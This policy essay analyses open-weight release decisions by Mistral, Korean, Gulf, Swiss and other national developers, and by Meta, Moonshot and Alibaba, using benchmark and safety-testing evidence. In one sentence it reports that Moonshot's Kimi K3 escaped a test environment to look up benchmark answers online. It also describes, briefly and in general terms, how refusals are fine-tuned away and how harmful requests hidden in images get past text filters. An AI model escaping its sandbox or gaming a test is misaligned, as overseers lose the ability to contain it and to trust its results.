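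Once someone has fine-tuned the refusals out of a downloaded copy, it hardly matters whether the model originally refused 96.6% of malicious requests or 51%. To judge the danger of publishing a model, one needs to know what it can do without its refusals. Mistral gave partners a version with reduced moderation, which is closer to a model without refusals, so the partners' test results would be more informative than the refusal rate.

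The wording of a request also matters. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) reports a test in which models tried to break into 100 purpose-built web applications and APIs. Large 4 refused none of the tasks. Refusing would have been a mistake because the targets were legitimate, but an attacker can describe a real target as a practice exercise.

Newer tests deal with some of these problems. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index that tests whether models still refuse when users try common tricks, and runs open models without outside filters. It also gives credit for answering harmless requests, so a model can't get a high score by refusing everything. This compares the models as published more fairly, but a high score still depends on refusals that a user can remove. Britain's AISI measures ability more directly,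 with hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty and simulated networks where a model must plan and carry out a long attack.

Mistral's figure also covers only hacking, so it doesn't show whether Large 4 could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Amodei expects defenders to have the most trouble keeping up in that area. A model that refuses most hacking requests may refuse fewer requests about weapons, and even a model that refuses both may have dangerous knowledge. If Large 4 counts as a model with systemic risk under EU law, Mistral must assess such dangers.

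### The 2025 tests and Mistral's record on disclosure

Earlier Mistral models did badly on an outside test of these subjects. In 2025 Enkrypt AI, an American company that sells AI security products, tested two models that process both images and text, Pixtral-Large and Pixtral-12B. It found them 18 to 40 times more likely than comparable models to produce dangerous chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear information, according to Davies, in *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation*. Pixtral-Large was 60 times more likely to produce material about child sexual exploitation than OpenAI's GPT-4o or Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The harmful instructions were hidden in image files, where filters that check only text would miss them.

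Mistral replied that it had a "zero tolerance policy on child safety" and would study the results. It also said it was working with Thorn, a child protection organisation, to test for such failures. Thorn told Davies that it was not currently running such tests with Mistral, although the two were in discussions.

Enkrypt had a commercial interest in alarming results, and a ratio can mislead without the underlying rates, since "sixty times" could mean 60% against 1% or 6% against 0.1%. The ratios also don't show whether the weapons information was accurate or hard to find elsewhere, but they suggest that Mistral's safeguards were far weaker than those of two American competitors at the time. Large 4's refusal rate for hacking may reflect progress since then, but it doesn't show whether Mistral's safeguards also improved on weapons or child safety.

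Mistral has also disclosed little about how it builds its models. The *Mistral Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models gives Mistral Medium 3 zero on each of its first 26 indicators, which cover training data, computing power and energy. Mistral says on its help pages that it does not communicate about its training datasets. When the company published Large 3, Liesenfeld (2025), writing in the European Open Source AI Index, accused it of "open-washing" for releasing the weights but keeping the data secret.

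Mistral has been more open about Large 4's hardware, naming the type and number of chips and saying that it used its own data centres. Disclosing the training data would matter more for safety, since it would help outsiders find out whether the model had learned from material on dangerous viruses or cyberattacks.

### The best open model on cyber?

Stock called Large 4 "the best open-weight model on cyber in particular and coding". Mistral's own chart contradicts the claim about cyber. It shows Large 4 scoring 51% on the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, behind Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 57%.

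The Cyber Index combines three tests of defensive work. Models look for security flaws in source code, reproduce some of them and write patches that leave the software working. None of the tests requires a model to build a working exploit (Artificial Analysis, 2026). BB Arena's test is closer to an attack, because the models get no source code and must complete and prove four successive steps to solve a task. The table compares five open models on the Cyber Index, one of its three parts (CyberGym-E2E) and BB Arena.

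| Open model | Cyber Index | CyberGym-E2E | BB Arena tasks solved (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57% | 76% | 21 |
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 56% | 79% | 12 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 51% | 79% | 3 |
| Z.ai GLM-5.3 Flash | 50% | 74% | 8 |
| Z.ai GLM-5.3 | 36% | 29% | 8 |

Stock's claim comes closest to being true on CyberGym-E2E, where Large 4 ties for first place in this group. More generally, independent results support the view that cybersecurity is one of the model's strengths, though that doesn't make it the best in the field. Downing noted in early October that its best result was on a cyber test, and LeMagIT concluded that Artificial Analysis' tests confirmed Mistral's claims about cybersecurity but showed weaknesses in programming.

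On BB Arena, Large 4 came last of the nine ranked open models. It proved 80 of the 400 steps, and could often begin an attack but rarely proved all four steps in the same task. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 21 tasks, one fewer than the leader, Claude Opus 5.

Rankings like these depend heavily on the test. BB Arena, which sells security exercises for training AI, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol solved fewer tasks than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Barry put GLM-5.3 first among open models on Epoch AI's cyber index in October, shortly before Mistral published Large 4's weights, but GLM-5.3 comes last of the five models on two of the measures in the table. At best, Large 4 shares the lead on one test and has no clear advantage in hacking over the models the Chinese developers had published.

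### Would others have refused?

Most near-frontier developers are willing to publish the weights of strong models. Of the nine in the United States and China, Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi had already done so when Large 4 came out, and Amazon followed in December with Ergo. Some of them might have objected to a particular feature of Large 4, but DeepSeek and Xiaomi had published models that scored higher on the Cyber Index. The release of Large 4 therefore does not look like a case of the unilateralist's curse.

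The release of Large 4 also added little to what an attacker could already download. Mistral offers a compressed version that runs on four NVIDIA B200 or B300 chips, but attackers could already use DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which has about half as many parameters and cost BB Arena $33 to run through the whole test, compared with $104 for Large 4. Large 4's lead in coding could help someone write malicious software, but it is a point or less on one benchmark and is unlikely to change what attackers can do. On this evidence, the release best fits the view that one more developer changes little.

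The benefits were partly redundant too. Defenders willing to use Chinese models already had stronger ones. Large 4 is more valuable to a bank or government agency that won't use Chinese models, and it gives everyone a fallback if Chinese developers stop publishing. Even users who avoid Chinese models have another choice. Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, a comparison of open models, scores Large 4 at 26 for general ability and Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, at 31.

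The case gives people who worry about additional developers a different reason for concern, which is that Mistral itself chose the release date, the testers and the evidence it showed the public. This did little damage because similar models were already available, but the same procedure could let a mistake through if Mistral were the first to openly release a model with a dangerous ability. If the leading Chinese developers stopped releasing their models openly, Mistral could be first sooner than its current lag suggests. It could also gain more customers by publishing, though it might instead keep such a model closed and charge for access, as it did with the first Mistral Large.

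## Release decisions in South Korea, the Gulf, Switzerland, Canada, India and Japan

Mistral set its own terms for releasing Large 4, but many developers in other middle powers depend on a government for chips or money, and that government may want them to publish. Judging each decision requires knowing what the developer released and under what licence, how far the model trailed the frontier, which dangers the developer had tested for, who could have stopped the release, and why it went ahead. The most evidence comes from South Korea, because its government has paid several companies at once to build models.

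### The Korean contest

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT runs a competition between AI developers instead of backing a single national champion. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) reports that 15 groups applied in 2025 and five were selected, each led by one of Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage. The ministry subsidises chips, data and hiring, compares the models about every six months and drops the weakest team. It expects to choose two finalists in February 2027, according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026). The programme aims to end technological, cultural and economic dependence on foreign models, according to *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026), by the law firm Shin & Kim.

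Accounts differ on whether contestants have to publish their models. Kan and colleagues write that the rules require contestants to open-source all technical components. Asia Business Daily's *Naver, SKT, LG, NC, Upstage Selected as "National AI" Teams* describes an incentive rather than a requirement, with the ministry giving high marks to policies that let other companies use the models commercially. Under either account, a team that kept its weights private for safety reasons would have risked its place and its subsidy. All four teams in the second round published their newest models in July 2026.

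In the formal model, a reward for publishing lowers each developer's action threshold, the estimated value above which it publishes. For four developers with independent errors considering the harmful release with V* = −1, a subsidy that lowered the threshold from zero to −0.5 would raise the chance that at least one publishes from 50% to 77%. The ministry also settled its openness policy roughly a year before anyone knew what the July models could do.

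The ministry has shown that it will remove a team for breaking a rule. NC AI finished last in the first evaluation, in January 2026, but the ministry also disqualified Naver, whose model used vision and audio encoders from Alibaba's Qwen family. These components turn pictures and sound into a form the model can process. Naver replied that it had built its own encoders and could swap them in at any time. Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026) reports that the ministry refused to reinstate Naver because the company had failed the project's "sovereignty" requirements.

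That rule protects independence from foreign technology. Public safety played no part in the decision, and Naver was one of the contestants with a published framework for dangerous AI. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Naver and 15 other companies promised to define intolerable risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. Naver's framework calls for testing its most capable models every three months, or sooner if their performance rises sixfold.

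The public scoring of the contest has no separate category for danger. Benchmarks count for 40 points, expert reviews for 35 and user tests for 25. The teams' work did, however, produce some safety data. On 27 August 2026 the government opened 29 training datasets that the five original teams had built with public money, including red-teaming data from attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, according to Shin & Kim's *「독자 AI 파운데이션 모델」 프로젝트로 확보한 AI 학습용 데이터 29종 본격 개방* (2026). Such data can help a developer train a model to refuse, but it does not show what the model could do for someone who removed the refusals.

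### SK Telecom's A.X models

SK Telecom, a mobile operator, unveiled A.X K1 on 28 December 2025. With 519 billion parameters, it was the first Korean model above 500 billion. The company published the weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 is more restrictive, requiring a separate agreement from hosting businesses that earn more than $20 million a year.

SK Telecom's main reason for releasing A.X K1 was industrial. The model is too large for most Korean firms to run, so the company presented it as a "teacher model" that would pass its knowledge to models of 70 billion parameters or fewer. An SK Telecom representative told Computer Weekly that it would serve as "digital social overhead capital", a kind of public infrastructure. According to CNAS, the project's technical report also cites the aim of reducing reliance on foreign proprietary models.

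The technical report appeared on 7 January 2026, and Digital Today relayed its claim that A.X K1 matched or beat widely used large models such as DeepSeek-V3.1 on major benchmarks. But in SK Telecom's model card, *A.X K1*, the model beats DeepSeek-V3.1 on only one of nine tests in the mode that answers without a long chain of reasoning. That test measures how well a model follows instructions (44.3 against 37.8). A.X K1 trails even on the KMMLU exam questions, which test Korean knowledge (73.0 against 78.7), and on a standard programming test (79.9 against 87.8). Anyone could already download DeepSeek-V3.1, so A.X K1 added a Korean supplier without adding much ability.

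Its successor, A.X K2, has 688 billion parameters and the same licence. SK Telecom said it equalled or surpassed DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a large Qwen 3.5 model, both less than six months old, on two mathematics tests and two Korean ones. Across 14 benchmarks, it improved on A.X K1 by an average of 32 percentage points. The company carried out four rounds of additional training to check the model's efficiency and the quality and stability of its answers. Neither the announcement nor the model card for a compressed version, SK Telecom's *A.X K2*, gives test results for hacking or for biological and chemical weapons. The card's one detailed test measures whether the model can find a fact in a very long text.

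The compressed version runs on four NVIDIA B200 chips, the same number as Mistral's. Hugging Face recorded 43 downloads of it in a month, so few people seem to be using it. Low demand reduces casual misuse but not the risk from a determined attacker, who needs only one copy.

Both SK Telecom and the ministry could have stopped these releases. The ministry had less leverage over A.X K1 than over some other entries because SK Telecom had bought its own chips, but the government could still have withdrawn its funding or dropped the team. The government is also a customer, and SK Telecom has made three compressed versions of A.X K1 with the Ministry of National Defense for the army, navy, air force and marines. Any foreign army can download the original weights, which suggests that the defence ministry did not consider the model dangerous in other hands.

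### What Upstage and LG tested

The start-up Upstage released Solar Open 2 in July 2026. Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 250-billion-parameter model and justifies publishing it by Korea's need for an openly available frontier model that is strong in Korean. The report documents the tests of ability in unusual detail. Solar Open 2 beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 3 of 16 English benchmarks, tied on one and trailed on 12. It beat Mistral Medium 3.5 on all but one, a difficult test of command-line work. Upstage ran all the models through its own testing software, which could favour its own model, so the mostly unfavourable result against DeepSeek is more believable than the favourable one against Mistral.

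Solar Open 2 was weakest at software engineering in real repositories and terminals, which takes skills that also matter for hacking, but it was catching up quickly. It scored 70.4% on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether a model can repair faults in real programs, up from 15.4% for the previous Solar model. Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) on the earlier model is dated 5 January, and Upstage published Solar Open 2 in July, so the improvement took little more than six months. Testing the January model for dangerous capabilities would have revealed little about the July model.

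The evaluation chapter has no test of whether Solar Open 2 could help with a cyberattack or a weapon. Upstage did train one of twelve specialist versions for safety, and then trained a single model to imitate all twelve. In a blind comparison over 835 turns of Korean conversation, evaluators preferred Solar Open 2 to DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 44% to 27%, with its largest advantage in alignment, honesty and safety. Upstage attributes this to Korean norms, including ideas about which requests count as harmful. A Korean user may well get more appropriate refusals from Solar than from a Chinese model, but fine-tuning can remove those refusals from a downloaded copy.

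LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 received more credit for caution. The ministry rated it highly for reliability and risk management, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026). The ministry did not publish individual teams' scores, so outsiders cannot tell whether the experts examined dangerous abilities or ordinary business risks such as wrong answers. Only 2.4 points out of 35 separated the best and worst teams in the expert assessment, so the experts found little difference between LG and the teams that the ministry did not praise for managing risk.

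### Motif, the strongest and the least supervised

Motif Technologies took the place left by Naver's disqualification. By the ministry's account, its Motif 3 scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in August 2026, ranking it tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China. Kan and colleagues called it the best non-Chinese open model at the time, well ahead of the leading American open models. Some people suspected contestants of tuning their models to the benchmarks. The ministry commissioned a check from Artificial Analysis, which found no evidence of overfitting or memorised answers, according to Money Today's *'National Representative AI' Selection Competition 'Dokpamo', Major Overhaul Next Year?* (2026).

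This result is hard to reconcile with Mistral's position. Large 4 scored 38 on the same index in early October, yet a ranking that month placed it above every Korean model. Artificial Analysis may have changed its scoring between August and early October, as it did in late October. If the August and early October scores are comparable, Motif was ahead of Mistral, and the count of borderline near-frontier developers outside the United States and China should be two instead of one.

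Motif also shows that a capable developer can be very small. Kan and colleagues report that it has fewer than 30 staff, has raised $17 million and uses 768 B200 chips. They estimate that the computing for Motif 3, including experiments, cost about $15 million. Many companies and nearly any government could afford that, but they would also need people as skilled as Motif's. The model Motif built on this budget is behind both the frontier and the leading Chinese open models.

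The ministry then eliminated Motif, citing weaker usability. Motif had the best benchmark scores of the four teams but came last in both the expert and user assessments. Kan and colleagues call the result baffling. They also heard that some reviewers feared foreign investors could take Motif's technology abroad, although they say the rules required Motif to publish its components anyway.

Motif's elimination from the contest reduced the government's influence over the country's strongest developer. The ministry can't threaten to withdraw support, because Motif no longer receives any through the contest and has no special help coming. The company also no longer needs to publish to stay in the contest, and may prefer to sell access to its next model. Kan and colleagues think it might have to leave Korea to find money and chips. In that case, investors in another country could decide whether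 to release Motif 4.

### Korea's next decisions

South Korea will soon face a harder release decision. Its science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, plans to have a cybersecurity model by the end of 2026, built by training an existing Korean model on security data, according to Telecompaper's *South Korea plans sovereign cybersecurity AI model by year-end*. Telecompaper's *SKT forms security AI consortium with major Korean cybersecurity companies* reports that SK Telecom and Upstage have formed a 14-member group with nine security companies to develop such a model for the government.

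So far the Korean programme has rewarded openness in general-purpose models that Chinese developers had already matched. A specialist model that is good at finding security flaws could be more useful to an attacker than any of those models. The two companies could limit it to chosen partners, as Mistral does with its penetration-testing variant. That would slow down people who lack good security data, but a skilled group could still train A.X K2 further for the same task, because its weights are public.

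The government has also allocated 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) to a separate frontier programme that begins in March 2027. Kan and colleagues estimate the existing contest's total budget at about $350 million. Its original goal was to reach about 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, but officials now concede that Anthropic's Mythos and other advances have made this much harder. Bae told the National Assembly that the contest would now try to approach the level of widely used open-weight models, while the new programme would address previously unsolvable problems and cyber threats.

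Critics quoted by Lee doubt that Korea needs both. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public agencies to drop the first project's models once a better Korean one exists. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to first define what the frontier programme should achieve and how long it should take. The release policy matters just as much. A model that could defend the country against Mythos-level attacks could probably also carry them out, so a habit of openly releasing models that trail the frontier would be a poor guide to whether to release it.

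### Falcon, K2-Think and Apertus

The United Arab Emirates began publishing models earlier than Korea. The Technology Innovation Institute, a state research body in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 40B in May 2023. It first demanded royalties from commercial users, then switched to the Apache 2.0 licence within days. It released the larger Falcon 180B that September under a licence that required permission to sell hosted access to the model. Like the licence for Mistral's Large 2, this protects the developer's business but doesn't stop a criminal who has the file from using it.

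The university MBZUAI and the technology group G42 followed with K2-Think in September 2025. It has 32 billion parameters and an Apache 2.0 licence, and its makers promoted it as evidence that a small model could reason as well as much larger ones. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* calls it a flagship of the UAE's sovereign AI and notes that it came only months after the announcement of Stargate UAE, a huge data centre project with American partners. K2-Think adapts Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose weights were already public, so Alibaba could not have stopped its release. The Emirati decision therefore depended on an earlier Chinese one, and K2-Think's developers could decide only whether to release the reasoning ability that their own training had added.

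The Technology Innovation Institute and G42 joined Naver in making the Seoul promises of 2024. The framework G42 published in 2025 sets thresholds for help with biological weapons and for offensive hacking. These are the right subjects, but a threshold restricts a release only if a model comes near it and someone checks. K2-Think was unlikely to test the framework seriously, because its base model was modest and had been public for a year.

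Switzerland has made the most open release in this group. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Along with the weights, they published the training code and the means to reproduce the training data. They wanted a public model that anyone could inspect and that institutions could run themselves. Publicly funded researchers made the decision, since no company had an investment to recover.

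Outsiders can therefore search Apertus's training material for dangerous biology or attack code, which they cannot do for Large 4. A malicious developer could use the same material to work out how to rebuild the model with whatever the Swiss team left out. This risk hardly matters at present, because someone who wanted a dangerous model would start with a better one. CNAS places Apertus, like all sovereign models trained from scratch, far behind the frontier.

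### Canada, India and Japan

Cohere, a Toronto company that sells AI to businesses, published the weights of Command R+ in 2024 and Command A in 2025 for non-commercial use only. Companies that want to use them commercially need an agreement with Cohere. In Upstage's comparison, Solar Open 2 beat a newer open-weight Cohere model, the 218-billion-parameter Command A+, on 15 of 16 English tests. Command A+ scored 14.4% on SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 69.6% for Mistral Medium 3.5. A score that low suggests the model did not work well with Upstage's testing software.

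Cohere also signed the Seoul promises. As fits a company with corporate customers, its safety framework focuses on the harms most likely to arise in business use, such as insecure code, and on misuse such as writing malware.

At a summit in Delhi in February 2026, the Indian government presented models from two projects it supports. Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, showed models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters that it had trained from scratch, and published the weights soon afterwards under Apache 2.0. Param2 comes from BharatGen, a publicly funded, university-led project that also releases open weights. Both projects aim to serve India's many languages, in which foreign models are often weaker. The government supplied money and computing power, so it could have made caution a condition of its support. Instead, it presented the models as national achievements, so it is unlikely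 to restrain their developers.

Release choices vary more widely in Japan. The National Institute of Informatics coordinates LLM-jp, a research project that trains models from scratch and publishes their weights, data and code. The telecoms company NTT also trained its model, tsuzumi 2, from scratch, but offers it only as a commercial product. Neither LLM-jp nor NTT has produced a model near the frontier.

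State funding in Japan does not oblige a developer to publish everything. NEDO, a government agency that funds technology, describes a project by the company ABEJA to make two models, one with up to 50 billion parameters and one with up to 10 billion. ABEJA planned to share models, some training code and lessons learned. For commercial reasons, it planned to keep private the versions it trained further for business tasks and offer them through its own platform. Withholding them would be a weak safety measure, because the published models already contain most of the knowledge and another developer can do the further training.

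State-funded models can be narrow. In another project in NEDO's programme, the company Asilla is adapting models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters, to recognise suspicious incidents in security camera footage, using eight million of its own video recordings. Publishing such a model would raise questions about surveillance and privacy, but it would not help anyone carry out a cyberattack or create a virus.

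### The models that stayed closed

*Open Weights and Sovereign AI* lists three government-backed projects as closed: Brazil's SoberanIA, Oman's Moein and a Vietnamese model from the company Viettel. There is no sign that any of them was kept closed because it was dangerous, or that any could do something that published models could not. Moein is for internal government use and Viettel's model is a pilot for public administration, which are sufficient reasons not to offer them for download. SoberanIA was closed at launch but could still be released later.

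Meta, by comparison, held back Muse Spark from open release because of danger. Its internal reviews found that the model's chemical and biological abilities crossed the company's "high risk" threshold before it added safeguards. Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, said the model was not suitable for open release in its current form. The result without safeguards was the relevant one for that decision because users can strip safeguards from published weights. None of the developers covered in this section is known to have announced a similar finding.

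### The decisions compared

The table sets the main decisions side by side. The lags are minimums based on each model's age.

| Model | Access | Lag on 3 December 2026 | Who could have stopped it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K2 (South Korea) | Open weights, Apache 2.0 | at least 4 months | SK Telecom or the ministry | National industry and independence |
| Solar Open 2 (South Korea) | Open weights | at least 4 months | Upstage or the ministry | An open model with strong Korean |
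| Motif 3 (South Korea) | Open weights | at least 4 months | Motif or the ministry | Entry in the national contest |
| K2-Think (UAE) | Open weights, Apache 2.0 | at least 14 months | MBZUAI and G42 | Showing what a small model can do |
| Apertus (Switzerland) | Weights, data and code | at least 11 months | Public universities | A transparent public model |
| Command A+ (Canada) | Open weights | at least 4 months | Cohere | Business adoption |
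| Sarvam 105B (India) | Open weights, Apache 2.0 | at least 9 months | Sarvam or the government | Indian languages and independence |
| ABEJA's models (Japan) | Partly open, business versions closed | not measured | ABEJA or NEDO | Sales through its own platform |
| Moein (Oman) | Closed | not measured | The government | Internal government use |

None of these developers is known to have published a capability that American and Chinese developers had judged too dangerous to release, or to have withheld one because of danger. Commercial interest and national policy explain the choices in the table, including decisions to keep models closed. Where direct comparisons exist, Chinese developers had already published models at least as strong overall. Even Motif 3, the best of the group, ranked behind Chinese open models.

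The evidence is weaker for particular dangers. Overall scores for reasoning and programming do not show whether a model could help someone make a virus, and the public documents for A.X K2 and Solar Open 2 include no test that would. These developers have probably released nothing exceptional because they trail the leaders, not because their procedures would have caught a dangerous model. South Korea's cybersecurity model may be the first release to test those procedures.

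## Whether developers judge independently and what makes them hold back

The formula for the unilateralist's curse assumes that each developer judges a release independently and cares only about its effect on the world. Bostrom and colleagues also assume that a release has the same value whoever makes it. Many developers of national models depart from all three assumptions, because they follow similar policies, start from the same few base models and want the release to come from their own country.

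### A shared habit of openness

In *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, Pablo Chavez counted release decisions in the CNAS index of sovereign AI projects, which he helped create. In January 2026 the index had 50 government-backed language-model projects, and 43 of them (86%) had published their weights or promised to. Of these, 26 had permissive licences, 11 had published with restrictions and 6 had announced open weights but not yet released them. Three projects were closed, and the status of the other four was unclear. Typical restrictions, such as requiring users to credit the developer or banning commercial use, do little to prevent misuse.

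If developers had judged independently, with scattered errors, they would probably have disagreed more. If the typical release had a true value near zero, each developer would publish about half the time, and roughly 23 of the 46 projects with a known status would be open. The typical release would need a value of about +1.5 for independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 to produce 43 open projects, and nearly every developer would recognise that a release that good was worth publishing. In neither case would one unusually optimistic developer be overruling the rest.

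A shared policy explains the pattern better. Six projects promised open weights before releasing anything, probably before anyone could test a finished model. Projects that adapt an existing model generally keep its licence, so the original developer has already made part of the decision for them. Governments also have overlapping motives. CNAS lists security, economic growth, culture and autonomy, and finds that most countries see sovereignty as the ability to run, modify and govern a model at home. A government could do this with a private model, but publishing the weights lets local companies and agencies use it without negotiating access.

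The 43 decisions do not show what these developers would do with a dangerous model. CNAS places the from-scratch models far behind the frontier, and the adapted ones start from weights that anyone can download, so publishing was an easy choice. A public index also leaves out any model that an army or intelligence agency keeps secret. A government with a habit of openness might stop to test its first model with a dangerous ability, or it might publish it anyway. If publishing such a model is a mistake, most of these developers would make it, and one more developer with the same habit would add little risk.

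### The same few base models

In Chavez's data, 23 of the 50 projects build at least partly on a disclosed base model. Some use more than one, which makes 36 uses in total.

| Base model family | Developer | Disclosed uses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Meta | 14 | 39% |
| Mistral and Mixtral | Mistral | 7 | 19% |
| Gemma | Google | 6 | 17% |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 5 | 14% |
| Whisper | OpenAI | 3 | 8% |
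| Other | not named | 1 | 3% |

Saudi Arabia's ALLaM, Indonesia's Sahabat-AI, Greece's Krikri and Chile's Latam-GPT all build on Llama, so their capabilities are correlated. If a version of Llama can write a certain kind of attack code, the models adapted from it start with that ability. They start without it if Meta kept the subject out of the training data. Further training can add abilities, but national projects usually focus it on language and local knowledge.

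Developers who share a base model can also make correlated mistakes. A team that adapts Llama may rely on Meta's safety tests instead of repeating them. If those tests missed a danger, every team that relied on them would underestimate it in the same way. The size of this effect is unknown because the index counts base models, not errors. It could be large enough to matter, since ten developers whose errors are half shared pose about the same risk as four or five independent ones.

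For adapted models, however, the more important decision was usually the earlier one to release the base weights. Five companies made nearly all of those decisions, and the 23 projects built on the weights they released. Counting the projects as 23 separate judgements about danger would overstate the number of independent deciders several times over. The 21 projects that train wholly or partly from scratch are more likely to judge independently, although they may still use the same public data and tests.

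The source of the shared errors may be moving from the United States to China. Before 2025, only one project in the index, Singapore's SEA-LION, used China's Qwen. One more project did so in each quarter of 2025, two of them in Thailand, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Uganda. Chavez estimates that at this pace, Chinese weights could be the basis for about a quarter of new sovereign models by the end of 2027. Chinese models already dominate everyday use of open weights. Mozilla reports that in August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese.

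This dependence also gives the suppliers a lot of influence. If Meta or Alibaba stops publishing its best models, many national projects lose their next base model at the same time. Both companies held back a flagship model in 2026.

### Meta's change of course

In July 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026, the company released Muse Spark as a closed model. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the model was unsuitable for open release as it stood, after it crossed the "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological abilities.

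Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes how the company reached such decisions. Testers examined Muse Spark with and without its protections, and the company's safety framework covered chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Meta judged the model safe enough to offer as a service, where it could keep those protections in place, so withholding the weights for safety reasons was consistent with offering the service.

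Meta also had commercial reasons to keep the model closed. It had spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI and was paying very large sums to recruit researchers. *Life After Llama* interprets the closed release as an investment in the abilities that matter most for Meta's products. Safety and profit both favoured a closed model in April, so the decision alone does not show how much restraint Meta would exercise when the two conflict.

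The commercial case then changed. On 10 August Meta published Muse Glimmer, a family of small open models, and promised to open Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model. *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg presented American open models as the answer to DeepSeek and Moonshot, and suggests that Meta also wanted to stand out from its closed rivals, reassure investors and gain political support. Three weeks later Meta released the stronger Muse Spark 1.3 but had not decided whether to open it, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Wang called the new model competitive with Claude Fable 5.1, which would make Meta another near-frontier developer.

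On 15 October, about six months after the first Muse Spark, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) states that Meta gave the model additional safety training because its weights would be open, and that the model had met the framework's thresholds. The announcement emphasises strong safeguards but does not report the result that matters for open weights, which is whether the model's chemical and biological abilities without safeguards had fallen below the threshold that Muse Spark crossed in April.

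By then Meta had less to lose commercially. The licence limited commercial use, and Meta had released a stronger model, Muse Wonder, earlier the same week, according to AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026). The extra training may have made the release safer, but Meta's policy also moved in the same direction as its business and its political argument.

### What Moonshot left out

Moonshot limited the cyberattack ability of its best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before publishing it. The company removed cyberattack-related material from the model's training so that the release would not extend what freely available models could do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of the company's in-house test, in which a model tries to exploit real software flaws.

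| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open weights) | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but erased only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. They also moved it from slightly above DeepSeek's model to slightly below it, which fits Moonshot's stated aim. The cuts had little visible effect on general programming. The released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5, so Moonshot probably lost little by holding back.

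Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot's explanation unusually frank for a product launch and points out that outsiders could not check the numbers before the weights were released. Since 4 November, outsiders have been able to test the released model but not the uncut version, so they still cannot verify Moonshot's 90.5% figure.

Leaving material out of training is a stronger measure than teaching refusals, because it limits what the model can do and not just which requests it will fulfill. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that the company made the new model by further training Kimi K3, so leaving material out stopped Moonshot from adding some hacking skill but did not erase what Kimi K3 had already learned. The measure is also not permanent, because a well-funded group with suitable data could add the missing training itself.

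Moonshot's reason was safety, but it was also under scrutiny and stood to gain from showing restraint, whether or not it would have held back otherwise. In July the White House had accused it of using banned NVIDIA chips. In August its Kimi K3 model had drawn criticism after escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. NIST, the American standards agency, had also found K3 better at hacking than GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open model in that field.

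A rule against exceeding the best open model stops open models from getting better at hacking only if every developer follows it. If DeepSeek published a model that solved 95% of the tasks, Moonshot could publish the uncut version of its own model without breaking the rule. The boldest developer would then set the limit for all the others, as in the unilateralist's curse, but here a single release also makes later ones look acceptable.

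### Alibaba's closed flagship

Alibaba withheld more than Meta or Moonshot did and gave less explanation. It released Qwen4-Max on 16 November only through its own apps and cloud services. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships, but Alibaba had only recently begun publishing weights for its Max models. The first was Qwen3.8-Max, from August, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean programming forum.

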